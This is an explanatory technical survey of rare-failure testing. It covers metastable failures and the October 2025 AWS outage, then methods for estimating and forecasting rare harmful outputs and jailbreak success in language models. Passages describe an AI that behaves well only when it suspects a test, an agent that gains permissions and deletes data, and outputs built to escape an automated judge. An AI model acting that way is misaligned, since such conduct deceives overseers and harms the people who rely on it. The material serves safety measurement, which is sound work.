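*Analyzing Metastable Failures*, a paper by Amazon employees, describes rare failures in which a system stays degraded after the original trigger has gone. A feedback loop keeps the system overloaded, often because clients retry failed requests.

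Suppose a server handles 1,000 requests a second in order of arrival, and users make 600 new requests a second. If a client gets no answer within one second, it abandons the request and tries again, up to three attempts in all. The server does not discard abandoned requests.

Now the server stops for ten seconds. Every request times out, so attempts rise from 600 in the first second to 1,200 in the second and 1,800 in each second after that. By the time the server restarts, 16,200 requests are waiting, and it spends the next 16 seconds answering requests that have already timed out. New requests time out while they wait, so 1,800 attempts still arrive each second and the queue grows by 800 a second. The server is working at full capacity, but no client gets an answer in time, even though the original problem is over.

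Without retries, 6,000 requests would have been waiting, and the server would have cleared them in 15 seconds. With retries, the outcome depends on how many new requests users make:

| New requests per second | Attempts per second if all fail | After a ten-second stop |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 900 | Recovers in a little over a minute |
| 600 | 1,800 | Stays overloaded |
| 900 | 2,700 | Stays overloaded |

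In this example, the server can recover from a disturbance on its own only if it receives fewer than 333 new requests a second, a third of its capacity. Between 333 and 1,000, it works normally until something disturbs it, then keeps failing after the disturbance ends. A load test that rises gradually to 900 would pass. To expose the danger, engineers have to overload or interrupt the system at a normal level of traffic, remove the disturbance and see whether service returns. They could end the failure by emptying the queue, stopping the retries or turning away enough users to bring new requests below 333 a second.

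*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) surveyed public reports of such outages. Huang (2022) told a conference that the team searched more than 600 incident reports and identified 21 metastable failures. These most commonly lasted four to ten hours. About 45% of the triggers were engineers' errors, such as faulty code or configuration, and about 35% were surges in load. Retries helped to sustain more than half of the failures. With only 21 cases, each percentage is based on a handful of incidents. The survey also cannot show how common these failures are, because companies choose which incidents to publish. At Amazon's cloud business, AWS, though, they account for four of the 15 major outages in a decade, according to *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*.

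Bronson and colleagues, quoted in Brooker (2021), consider the feedback loop the root cause because many triggers can start the same loop. Testers can therefore look for loops without guessing every trigger.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

An outage in AWS's Northern Virginia region on 19 and 20 October 2025 lasted about 14 and a half hours and combined a race condition with a prolonged overload. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes it in detail.

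DynamoDB is a database on which many other AWS services depend. A program called the Planner regularly draws up a list of the network addresses where DynamoDB can be reached. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, run independently, and each publishes the latest plan in the DNS, the internet's address directory. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, two of the Enactors interfered with each other:

1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, then met unusually long delays.
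2. The Planner produced many newer plans in the meantime, and the second Enactor published one of them.
3. The first Enactor finally published its old plan, replacing the newer one. Its earlier check was now out of date.
4. The second Enactor ran a clean-up that deleted very old plans, including the one that had just come into force.

DynamoDB's main address record for the region was now empty, and the inconsistent state prevented every Enactor from repairing it. Engineers restored the records by hand at 2:25 a.m.

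This fault is a race condition, meaning that it appears only when events happen in a particular order. AWS does not discuss which test could have exposed it, but deterministic simulation is the strongest candidate. For a single address record, the first Enactor has two steps, checking and publishing, and the second has three, checking, publishing and cleaning up. These five steps can interleave in ten ways. In two of them, the first Enactor checks before the second publishes, then publishes after the second does but before the clean-up. A simulator that chose among the ten orders at random would reproduce the failure in about one run in five, if it also made the first Enactor's plan old enough for the clean-up to delete.

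The engineers would also have needed an accurate simulation of the DNS service and an automatic check that the record was never empty, both of which are easier to specify now that the outage has happened.

The other methods would probably have missed the race condition. A covering array of settings does not vary the order of events, and no setting had an unusual value. A chaos experiment that shut down one Enactor would most likely have shown the other two taking over as intended. Slowing one down might have triggered the race by chance, but triggering it in the live service would have caused the outage. A load test might have lengthened the delays, but it too could have triggered the race only by chance.

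The overload occurred in EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers. An EC2 program keeps a lease on each physical machine and renews it every few minutes. The renewals depend on DynamoDB, so leases expired throughout the first part of the outage. When DynamoDB returned, the program had so many leases to re-establish that attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. As in the retry example, the overload continued after its trigger was gone. AWS had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 a.m. engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting the program's servers, which emptied the queues, and by 5:28 a.m. all the leases were back. Launches of new virtual servers did not return fully to normal until 1:50 p.m., largely because of further backlogs.

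A recovery test could plausibly have revealed this collapse if engineers had cut the lease program off from DynamoDB for a couple of hours and then restored the connection. AWS already ran large-scale tests and now plans additional ones that exercise lease recovery. It also plans to limit incoming work to another EC2 program based on queue length. Two Enactors are enough to reproduce the race condition, but a small simulated cluster would have recovered without trouble, because the lease program collapsed from having to handle a very large number of machines.

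### Objections and replies

None of these methods estimates the failure probability p, because engineers choose the test conditions without regard to how often those conditions occur in use. Practitioners say they use them to remove causes of failure and shorten recovery, and they can measure recovery time directly. In 289 recoveries of FoundationDB clusters in production, for example, the median time was 3.08 seconds, and 90% took no more than 5.28 seconds.

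Fault injection can also help bound the rate of outages. If engineers crash 300 servers, one at a time and under representative conditions, without causing an outage, the 3/n bound on the chance that such a crash causes one is 1%. Multiplying this by the actual rate of server crashes gives an upper bound on the rate of outages from that cause. This bound doesn't cover outages from causes that nobody has injected.

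That gap is the more serious objection, and practitioners partly answer it by injecting effects instead of causes. A hurricane, a cloud of volcanic ash and a rodent chewing through a cable can all cut off a data centre, so one exercise that simulates losing the data centre covers all three. The study by Yuan and colleagues supports this approach, because very different initial faults led to catastrophe through the same badly written error handlers.

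A tool that only crashes machines and cuts connections cannot reproduce faults in which a machine keeps running but sends false reports. In one failure that Yuan and colleagues examined, a client machine with faulty memory reported that almost every block of data it read was corrupt. The central server accepted the reports without checking them and marked good data as permanently lost for everyone.

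Randomising the faults helps, but the number of possibilities is enormous. A speaker from NIST described a cloud simulator with about 130 parameters, which gives about 10^101 combinations even with only six values for each. His group used a search algorithm to look for the worst combinations. He accepted that testers cannot find every failure before a system goes into service, and he was also looking for warning signs in running systems.

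The developers of Hadoop, the project that includes MapReduce, already had their own fault-injection tool, so the failures that Yuan and colleagues studied are probably ones that such tools miss. Many required a rare sequence of events before the injected error could do any harm, so the researchers recommend starting from each error handler and working backwards to a test that runs it. They also wrote a program, Aspirator, that checks source code for three simple mistakes in error handlers. In nine distributed systems it found 121 new bugs and 379 examples of bad practice, and developers had confirmed or fixed 143 of these. Aspirator would have caught the faults behind over 30% of the catastrophic failures in the study, but that figure overstates how well it would do on other failures, because the researchers identified the three mistakes from those same failures.

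Finally, tests in production can cause the outages they are meant to prevent. Google's exercises have caused accidental outages and sometimes lost revenue. The organisers reply that the same weakness would do more damage if it appeared when the right people were not standing by. They require a plan for reversing each test, monitor all the tests from a command centre and exempt services that they already know would fail. Their argument is a good one for a search engine, where an hour's outage does limited harm and engineers can restore the service, but it cannot justify disabling flight controls with passengers on board or risking the only copy of a hospital's records. Engineers have to test those failures on a copy or in a simulator, even though it may differ from the real system in a way that changes the result.

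## Measuring rare harmful outputs of language models

A conventional program usually responds to the same input in the same way every time, so in the formula p = Σ q(x) · f(x), where q is the operational profile, f(x) is either 0 or 1. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software that runs it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same query can therefore get a thousand refusals and then a harmful answer. For a language model, f(x) can be any number from 0 to 1. This number is the elicitation probability, the chance that a fixed query x produces the behaviour in question.

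A harmful answer can be rare because few queries produce it, or because ordinary queries produce it only very occasionally. Suppose two chatbots each give one harmful answer per million queries on average. With the first, one query in a million always gets a harmful answer and the rest never do. With the second, every query has a one-in-a-million chance of getting one. A tester who sends 1,000 different queries 1,000 times each has a 63% chance of catching the second chatbot but only a 0.1% chance of catching the first. Sending a million different queries once each would give a 63% chance of catching either one.

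### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Most safety tests vary the queries but check only one or a few answers to each. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much this approach misses. They took 313 harmful requests from a public test set called StrongREJECT, worded plainly and without jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safety training). They sent each request 10,000 times to five openly available chat models. For comparison, they recorded the answer each model gives when it always picks the most likely next token. Another language model scored every answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and answers scoring 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

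| Model | Queries answered harmfully in the single most-likely answer | Queries answered harmfully at least once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the number of harmful queries rose from five to about 230 as more answers were sampled per query. The ranking of the models also changed: Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B with few answers per query, but less safe beyond about 1,000.

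The last column includes a query if even one answer in 10,000 is bad, so the risk to one person asking once is lower than the column suggests. The figures matter to a company that serves millions of people and to anyone who can write a script that keeps asking.

### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

The experiment took more than 15 million answers and still says little about elicitation probabilities below 10^-4. Angell and colleagues therefore turned to importance sampling, which draws from a proposal distribution that makes failures common and then reweights them. Their proposal is a less safe variant of the model itself:

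1. Compare the model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) on harmful and harmless requests, and use the difference to build a variant that refuses less often.
2. Keep the variant close to the original, either by blending the two sets of token probabilities or by letting the variant write only the opening of each answer and the original model the rest.
3. Use the cross-entropy method on a tenth of the queries to choose how strongly to alter the model, how much to blend and when to switch.
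4. Draw answers from the chosen variant, judge them, and weight each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the variant.

Language models suit this method unusually well because they compute the exact probability of any answer they could write, so researchers don't have to estimate the weights. Engineers who simulate traffic, by contrast, have to estimate how often a real driver cuts in.

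Switching back to the original model also keeps the weights from becoming extreme. After the switch, each token multiplies both probabilities in the ratio by the same factor, so only the opening affects the weight. This should work well when the first few words determine whether the model refuses, but badly when an answer turns harmful only near the end.

Angell and colleagues report that they matched the results of naive sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, they could estimate elicitation probabilities of around 10^-4. At that probability, 500 naive samples would give an estimate of zero about 95% of the time.

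The check against naive sampling is weakest for the rarest answers. Its reference values came from the 10,000 samples per query, in which an answer with a probability of 10^-4 appears once on average. The comparison left out queries with a reference value of zero, so a query whose true elicitation probability is 10^-5 has about a 10% chance of being included. If it is included, its reference value is at least 10^-4, which is at least ten times too high, and an accurate estimate will look like an error.

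The researchers also tried 40 harmless but leading questions. Twenty invited sycophancy, or agreeing with users to please them. The other 20 invited hallucination, or inventing facts, for example about the mating habits of the imaginary Pacific tree octopus. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, importance sampling did at least as well as naive sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was largest where the fault was rarest.

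### New wordings and new queries

A precise estimate for one wording of a request is a poor guide to other wordings. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each without trying to make them more effective. The elicitation probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Phi-4 was 9.3 × 10^-7 with the original wording and 0.19 with the worst rewording, about 200,000 times higher.

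The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, so the researchers checked by ordinary sampling, drawing 100 answers to each of 100 requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the requests in their original wording and to 61% in the wording with the highest importance-sampling estimate. The share rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4. These results confirm that the models are sensitive to wording, although some of the individual ratios may be too high.

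A company wants to know about the queries it will receive, most of which nobody has tested. Let F(τ) be the share of queries whose elicitation probability is at most τ. If n new queries come independently from the same distribution, the chance that at least one of them exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n

If one test query in 1,000 has an elicitation probability above 0.1, then 1,000 new queries have a 63% chance of including at least one such query, and 5,000 have a 99.3% chance. Angell and colleagues estimated F from a random 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests and found that it predicted the worst cases in the other 70% well.

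That test was easier than it looks because the random split put different wordings of the same request on both sides. The chance that a request had none of its 25 wordings in the first part is about one in 7,500, so almost every "new" query was a paraphrase of one already measured. The result supports forecasts about new wordings of familiar requests much more than forecasts about unfamiliar requests. The forecast also assigns zero probability to anything worse than the worst query in the sample. Extrapolating further requires a fitted tail, which Jones and colleagues had proposed in 2025.

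### When nobody can find a bad input

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* deals with failures for which testers have no triggering input. Its example is an AI system that helps with engineering projects and must never suggest something that causes large-scale harm. Developers usually rely on adversarial training, in which a red team (people or programs playing the attacker) searches for inputs that cause the failure and the developers retrain the model on those inputs. This can miss failures because users may try things the red team never thought of, attackers may search harder than the red team did, or a capable system might deliberately behave well when it suspects a test.

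The Center proposes treating the red team as a procedure that draws inputs from some distribution, and estimating the chance that it would ever draw one that causes a failure. That chance can be above zero even if the team has found nothing. When every test passes, the best estimate available from the tests alone is the 3/n bound. The Center hopes to improve on this bound by examining the network's internal workings.

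Suppose a program that detects dangerous suggestions raises an alarm only when 20 internal quantities are all unusually large at once. In ordinary runs, each is large one time in 100. If the 20 are independent, the probability of an alarm is (1/100)^20, or 10^-40, which is too small to estimate by sampling.

The weak point is the assumption that the 20 quantities are independent. If they always rise together, the probability is one in 100. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to arguments for separately written programs. There is little reason to expect independence in a neural network, because every layer mixes the outputs of the one before. The Center therefore looks for descriptions of the activations in which independence approximately holds.

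One argument for the approach holds even if the estimates are rough. A system that only pretends to be safe must keep judging whether it is being tested, and it will occasionally judge wrongly. Dangerous suggestions of this kind are complicated, so a harmless system would almost never produce one by accident. The deceptive system should therefore be far more likely to produce one, even if both probabilities are tiny, and a rough estimate could distinguish the two systems. This works only if the deceptive system's mistakes would set off the detector, and the Center does not yet know how to build a reliable enough detector.

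The simplest method propagates a whole distribution through the network instead of single inputs. It models the inputs as a multivariate normal distribution, computes the mean and covariance of the first layer's output, approximates that output as normal too, and repeats this until the last layer, where it computes the probability of failure. Each step loses whatever does not fit a normal distribution, and the fit matters most in the tails. A second method models activations as sums of independent features, but it tends to learn the features that explain typical behaviour and miss those that appear only before a catastrophe.

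The Alignment Research Center acknowledged that these methods had not yet beaten importance sampling in its experiments. In a 2026 paper, Wilson Wu, Jacob Hilton and colleagues beat naive sampling, including on some rare events, but on untrained networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs.

### A benchmark with known answers

Gabriel Wu and Hilton, who both took part in the Center's research, turned the problem into a test with known answers. They fed sequences of random tokens to small transformers (the standard design for language models) with one, two or four layers, and asked how often a model would rank a particular token as the most likely next one. The same input always produces the same result, so a result is rare only if the inputs that produce it are rare. To establish the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs from each of eight distributions.

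Researchers have tried two kinds of method. Input search looks for token sequences that make the target token more likely and uses them for importance sampling. Activation extrapolation records the final activations from ordinary inputs, without searching for one that triggers the target. It splits each activation into a part that favours the target and a remainder, then combines every first part with every remainder. Ten thousand inputs give 100 million combinations, some of which may produce the target even though none of the real inputs did. The method treats the two parts as independent, but the rescaling it applies beforehand only makes them uncorrelated, which is a weaker property.

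In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, added a third approach, which is splitting carried out on activations instead of inputs. Text is awkward for splitting because changing one token can change everything, whereas activations are continuous and allow small steps. The procedure has three stages:

1. Run ordinary inputs, record the final activations and fit a heavy-tailed distribution to them.
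2. Score each activation by how far the target token is ahead of its strongest rival. The score is negative until the target wins.
3. Run splitting on this score until the threshold reaches zero, perturbing the copies in a way that keeps them typical of the fitted distribution.

Each method estimated the probabilities of 256 tokens whose true probabilities were between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Input search often found no triggering sequence for the rarest tokens and returned zero. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting gave the closest estimates on average, but its errors varied more from token to token.

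Splitting on activations still relies on an independence assumption, because the fitted distribution treats the rescaled activations as independent. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates to a poor fit in the tail. The procedure may also end at activations that no real text can produce, in which case it counts failures that cannot happen. Even the reference values are imprecise for the rarest tokens. A token with a probability of 10^-9 appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its reference value has a relative standard error of 48%.

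### Why the best method depends on the cost of being wrong

Parulekar and Liu found that the ranking of the methods reversed when they changed how they scored errors. Splitting scored better than activation extrapolation in nearly every comparison when overestimates and underestimates by the same factor counted equally, but activation extrapolation scored better when underestimates counted for much more.

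The measure that Wu and Hilton used, the Itakura–Saito loss, belongs to the second kind. For a true probability q and an estimate p, it is

q/p − ln(q/p) − 1

An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4. In a hypothetical comparison, half of method A's estimates are ten times too low and half are ten times too high, while all of method B's are 20 times too high.

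| Measure of error (lower is better) | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, in powers of ten | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Itakura–Saito loss | 4.1 | 2.0 |

Method A does better on the first measure and method B on the second. Someone deciding whether to release a model may well prefer B, because a false alarm delays the release, while a missed danger could do far more harm. Someone deciding which of many suspected problems to investigate first would waste effort on problems that B overestimates.

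However, the reversal does not show that B contains better information. Multiplying all of A's estimates by five, as a safety factor, would lower its Itakura–Saito loss to 1.6, which is better than B's. Choosing the right factor requires knowing how badly a method usually errs, which requires testing it on problems with known answers. Wu and Hilton applied such a correction, fitted to the true probabilities, partly because their measure becomes infinite when an estimate is zero. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would have the true probabilities in practice. Their own measure stays finite at zero and has an adjustable setting for how much more heavily to penalize underestimates, so testers have to state that preference openly.

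### Training the proposal

Later work in 2026 has mostly returned to random answers to a fixed query. The method of Angell and colleagues needs some harmful answers to tune the variant, and for a very rare behaviour there may be none. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, avoid this problem by training the proposal with a separate signal. Their example is an AI agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes important data. No natural score measures progress towards this failure, but the agent must issue a delete command to cause it, so training can make delete commands more likely. The researchers apply the exact definition of the failure only at the end, when they decide which runs to count.

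A signal that is too broad wastes samples on harmless runs, but one that is too narrow is more dangerous because the trained model undersamples some routes to the failure, which makes the estimate too low. To limit this, the training penalises the proposal for moving away from the original model and adjusts the penalty according to how uneven the weights are. The proposal can still miss some routes when the weights are even.

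Yang and colleagues also found an efficient way to obtain true probabilities for one kind of event, the appearance of a chosen token somewhere in the answer. At every step the model computes the probability of every token, including those it does not pick. The method adds up the chosen token's probability at each step until the token first appears, then averages these sums over many answers. The average converges to the exact probability as the number of answers grows. If the token has a probability of 10^-8 at each of ten steps, the answer contributes 10^-7 to the average even if the token never appears in it. The same answers provide estimates for every token in the vocabulary, and the resulting reference values had standard errors of around 1% even for the rarest events.

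Using this measure, they tested more than 300 events on GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and a version of Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion. For tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-7, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as naive sampling, with training included. On GPT-2, for events rarer than 10^-7, estimates from 128 answers had a 95th-percentile error that averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16. That is impressive for a one-in-a-billion event, but it would still leave a wide margin of error for a safety decision.

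### Moving effort between unfinished answers

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) do not use a proposal distribution in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. Their method resembles splitting and comes from molecular simulation. It starts many answers with the original model and pauses them after a certain number of tokens. It then groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end up harmful, copies answers in groups that have few, drops some from crowded groups, and adjusts the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. After several rounds, the total weight of the harmful answers is the estimate. The estimate is right on average however the answers are grouped, but the grouping determines how much it varies between runs.

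A judge's score for the first few words of an answer is not very informative, so Liu and colleagues first group unfinished answers by the model's activations and later switch to the judge's score. They tested this on TinyStories-33M, a tiny model that writes children's stories, with a toxic continuation of one story as the rare event. The best grouping needed about half as many samples as naive sampling. Grouping by the judge's score throughout needed more than twice as many, and random grouping more than five times as many.

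Two of the estimates are reported to be within 1% and 4.2% of the true value, but that value is itself an estimate with a standard error of about 28%. It is 1.24 × 10^-5 and comes from about a million naive samples, which implies that 13 of them were toxic stories.

With the same 14,336 samples, naive sampling would have a standard deviation of about 2.9 × 10^-5. The best weighted ensemble had 2.0 × 10^-5. When Liu and colleagues ran the method of Angell and colleagues, it had 3.7 × 10^-5, which is worse than naive sampling, although the method had saved a factor of ten on another task.

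The evidence is weaker for Llama-3.1-8B. The three kinds of harmful answer in the main comparison had probabilities of 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%, and each run used 1,024 samples. Naive sampling works well for the first two, and the weighted ensemble's estimates for them varied about as much as naive estimates would have, or slightly more. For the third, they varied about half as much. Each measure of this variation is based on five runs.

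One practical advantage of the method is that its samples remain useful when a company revises its definition of harm. Samples from a proposal built for the old definition may contain few examples of what the new one adds. When Liu and colleagues widened the definition of toxicity on another story and reused the old samples, the proposal-based estimates fell about 60% below the reference value. The weighted ensembles that used activations stayed within about 2% of it, because their samples came from the original model.

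### Learned scores and whole-answer sampling

One of the two baselines in these studies was twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024. It trains a function to predict whether an unfinished answer will end in the rare event, and uses the predictions to steer generation. The method can extend to subtle behaviours, but it learns from examples of the event, which testers lack. In Liu and colleagues' test on requests about illegal goods, where 0.25% of answers were harmful, it found no harmful answers and estimated their rate as zero.

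Dorman and colleagues (2026) start from complete answers, change parts of them, and favour changes that raise a score. They applied this method to the readability of stories from a TinyStories model. Small changes rarely turn one kind of answer into a very different one. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on events with probabilities below about 10^-5, it found none.

The table compares the main methods by what they need and how far anyone has checked them.

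| Method | Source | What the tester needs | Rarest events checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less safe variant as proposal | Angell and colleagues | Access to activations, and examples of harmful requests | About 10^-4, harmful answers from chat models |
| Splitting on activations | Parulekar and Liu | Access to activations, and one target token | About 10^-9, single tokens from models of up to four layers |
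| Trained proposal | Yang and colleagues | Ability to train the model, and a signal linked to the event | About 10^-9, chosen tokens in short answers |
| Weighted ensemble | Liu and colleagues | Ability to pause and copy unfinished answers, and a score | About 10^-5 on a tiny model, and 0.25% on Llama-3.1-8B |

The company that makes a model can meet all these requirements, but outside testers usually cannot because commercial services hide the activations and weights. A weighted ensemble can work without access to these by grouping answers on the judge's score alone, but that version performed worse than naive sampling on the toxic story.

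### Errors by the judge

Outside the token benchmarks, every one of these estimates depends on an automated judge. Suppose it recognises a share s of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones. The measured rate is then

s · p + f · (1 − p)

where p is the true rate. With s at 90% and f at one in 10,000, which would be very good for a judge, the results are as follows.

| True rate of harmful answers | Measured rate |
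|---|---|
| 10^-2 | 9.1 × 10^-3 |
| 10^-4 | 1.9 × 10^-4 |
| 10^-6 | 1.0 × 10^-4 |

For harmful-output rates below about 10^-4, the measurement mostly reflects the judge's mistakes. Neither more samples nor a more efficient estimator corrects this error.

The same arithmetic applies to the experiment with 10,000 answers per query. A judge that wrongly flags one answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of queries even if the model never gave a harmful one. The judge was a fine-tuned version of Gemma-2B, smaller than most of the models it assessed. But false alarms probably do not explain the main result. If they were equally common for every model, their rate could be at most about one answer in 50,000, because only 17.9% of queries to Olmo-3-7B had a flagged answer. That rate is too low to account for the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, though it might explain a good part of Olmo's figure.

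People can correct for false alarms by reading the flagged answers, and importance sampling helps because it collects many of them. Missed harms are harder to correct for. If the judge misses half of the harmful answers at random, the estimate is only halved, but if it fails to recognise an entire kind of harm, the estimate excludes that kind. Angell and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable model might produce harmful answers designed to escape detection.

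### Larger models, longer runs and rarer failures

The largest model in these studies, Phi-4, has about 14 billion parameters, and the most thoroughly checked methods were run on much smaller models. Leading commercial models are larger and often write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Nobody has shown that altering activations gives as good a proposal for these models, or that the heavy-tailed curve fitted to a four-layer network's activations would fit theirs.

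Output length is a more definite obstacle for importance sampling, because a weight is a product with one factor for every token. Suppose the original model gives each token of some harmful run 1% more probability than the proposal does. After 50 tokens the weight is about 1.6, but after 2,000 it is more than 400 million. An AI agent that browses, writes code and runs commands can easily produce more than 2,000 tokens. Switching back to the original model early avoids this problem only if the early part of the run determines whether it ends in harm, and an agent may decide to delete a database after hours of ordinary work. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend their formula to reasoning models and to long conversations with a simulated user, but they have not tested the extension.

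Estimates of very rare harms are hard to check because the true probabilities are unknown. Measuring a probability of 10^-9 to within 10% by naive sampling takes about 10^11 runs, and a judge must assess the output of each one. Researchers can therefore check their methods on very rare artificial events, such as the appearance of a chosen token, or on realistic harms that are fairly common. None of these studies checks an estimate much below 10^-4 for a realistic harm from a modern chat model.

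The original model assigns an exact probability to each harmful answer that a search finds. The sum of these probabilities over all distinct answers provides a partial check because it is a lower bound on the elicitation probability, provided the judge is right about the answers. The bound is very low for long answers because each exact wording is extremely improbable. If every token has a probability of one half, a 200-token answer has a probability of about 10^-60.

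It is even harder to check that the true probability is no higher than the estimate. For one request about belittling people, Angell and colleagues give Phi-4 an elicitation probability of 5.0 × 10^-12. If the model gave 10,000 harmless answers to that request, the 3/n bound would show only that the probability is below 3 × 10^-4, which is 60 million times higher than the estimate. Below that bound, the estimate depends on the assumption that the less safe variant misbehaves in all the ways the original would.

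## Forecasting failures at deployment scale from small evaluations

A safety evaluation of a language model typically uses hundreds or thousands of queries, while a popular model answers billions a day. If 1,000 queries all pass, the 3/n bound allows a failure rate as high as 0.3%, which would be three million failures a day at a billion daily queries.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed a way to get more information from the same small evaluation. They measure each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that it produces a harmful answer, rather than recording only whether it produced one. A jailbreak that works once in 10,000 attempts and one that works once in a billion will probably both fail in a single trial, but the first is much closer to being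 a practical danger. The elicitation probability can therefore serve as a score function, and researchers can extrapolate from the highest scores in the evaluation to the higher ones that will occur in deployment.

### Three measures of risk

Suppose users will send n queries with elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ. Jones and colleagues define three quantities that a developer might want to forecast:

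- Worst-query risk is the highest of these probabilities. It measures how well the most effective jailbreak in the deployment would work.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer if the model answers each query once, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

These measures can differ widely for the same model. If each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the worst-query risk is only 0.001% and no query exceeds the 50% threshold, but the aggregate risk is 63%.

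To forecast worst-query risk, behaviour frequency or aggregate risk, a developer needs to know how high the rarest elicitation probabilities are. Jones and colleagues estimate the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches, and use it as the forecast of worst-query risk. To forecast behaviour frequency, they find the n at which this probability equals the threshold. To forecast aggregate risk, they simulate a deployment, taking the common probabilities from the evaluation and the rare ones from the forecast.

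### Extending a line beyond the evaluation

The forecast takes four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each query in the evaluation.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p and can take any value, so a forecast score always converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, estimate the survival probability S(ψ), the share of all queries that score higher than ψ, and fit a straight line to its logarithm: ln S(ψ) = aψ + b. The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer.
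4. Extend the line to the score that one query in n exceeds, and convert that score back to a probability.

At the score ψₙ that one query in n exceeds, the survival probability is 1/n. Putting this into the equation of the line gives

−ln n = aψₙ + b

and therefore

ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a

Jones and colleagues print this equation with ln n − b instead of ln n + b, which does not follow from the line before it. Reversing the conversion in step 2 gives the forecast probability:

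pₙ = exp(−exp(−ψₙ))

Substituting for ψₙ shows that −ln pₙ is proportional to n^(1/a). Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies −ln pₙ by the same factor, so forecasts are easy to work out by hand.

Suppose the top 1% of queries in an evaluation reach an elicitation probability p of 10^-6 and the top 0.1% reach 10^-4. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, and it should fall by a third of its remaining value each time the fraction of queries shrinks by another factor of ten.

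| Share of queries | −ln p | Elicitation probability reached | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 13.8 | 10^-6 | Evaluation |
| Top 0.1% | 9.2 | 10^-4 | Evaluation |
| Top 0.01% | 6.1 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| Top 0.001% | 4.1 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| Top 0.0001% | 2.7 | 6.5% | Forecast |

If the best jailbreaks in an evaluation worked once in 10,000 attempts, the best of 100,000 jailbreaks would be forecast to work about once in 60 attempts. This forecast uses a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −19.5. Reversing the sign of b would change the forecast success rate for the top 0.001% from 1.7% to 99.6%.

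The same line implies that one query in 2.4 billion has an elicitation probability above 50%. At a billion queries a day, users would send such a query about every two and a half days.

That figure is very sensitive to errors in the evaluation. If the top 0.1% had reached 3 × 10^-4 instead of 10^-4, the line would put one query in 42 million above 50%, or about 24 a day. If they had reached only 3 × 10^-5, it would be one query in 3.9 trillion, or about one every ten years. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity, but the line still depends on only ten queries, however large the evaluation is.

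### Why the points might lie on a line

Jones and colleagues justify the straight line partly by extreme value theory. They assume, by analogy with training, that the scores have a shape parameter of 0, which puts them in the Gumbel family. When developers train a language model with more computing power, the logarithm of its average prediction error falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computing power. Searching more queries for a harmful answer is also a kind of optimisation, so the worst query found may become more effective in a similar way.

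The analogy makes the line plausible, but extreme value theory does not guarantee that it stays straight. The normal distribution also belongs to the Gumbel family, and its log survival probability bends steadily downwards. A line fitted to the highest scores from a normal distribution would produce forecasts that are too high, and the error would grow the further the line is extended. The case for the method therefore rests mainly on how well its forecasts have matched larger samples.

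### Dangerous instructions

The main test concerned instructions for making or handling ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents. For each substance, a version of Claude without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 queries designed to obtain those instructions. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast failures in deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They tested two Claude models and the base versions from which Anthropic had developed them.

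Judging the answers to so many queries would have been expensive, so most of the results use proxies. One is the probability that the model produces a particular sentence containing the dangerous fact, and another is the probability of the sentence's key word given the words before it. The computer can calculate either without generating an answer. But a model can reveal the same fact in many other sentences, so the probability of one sentence is far lower than the probability of a harmful answer.

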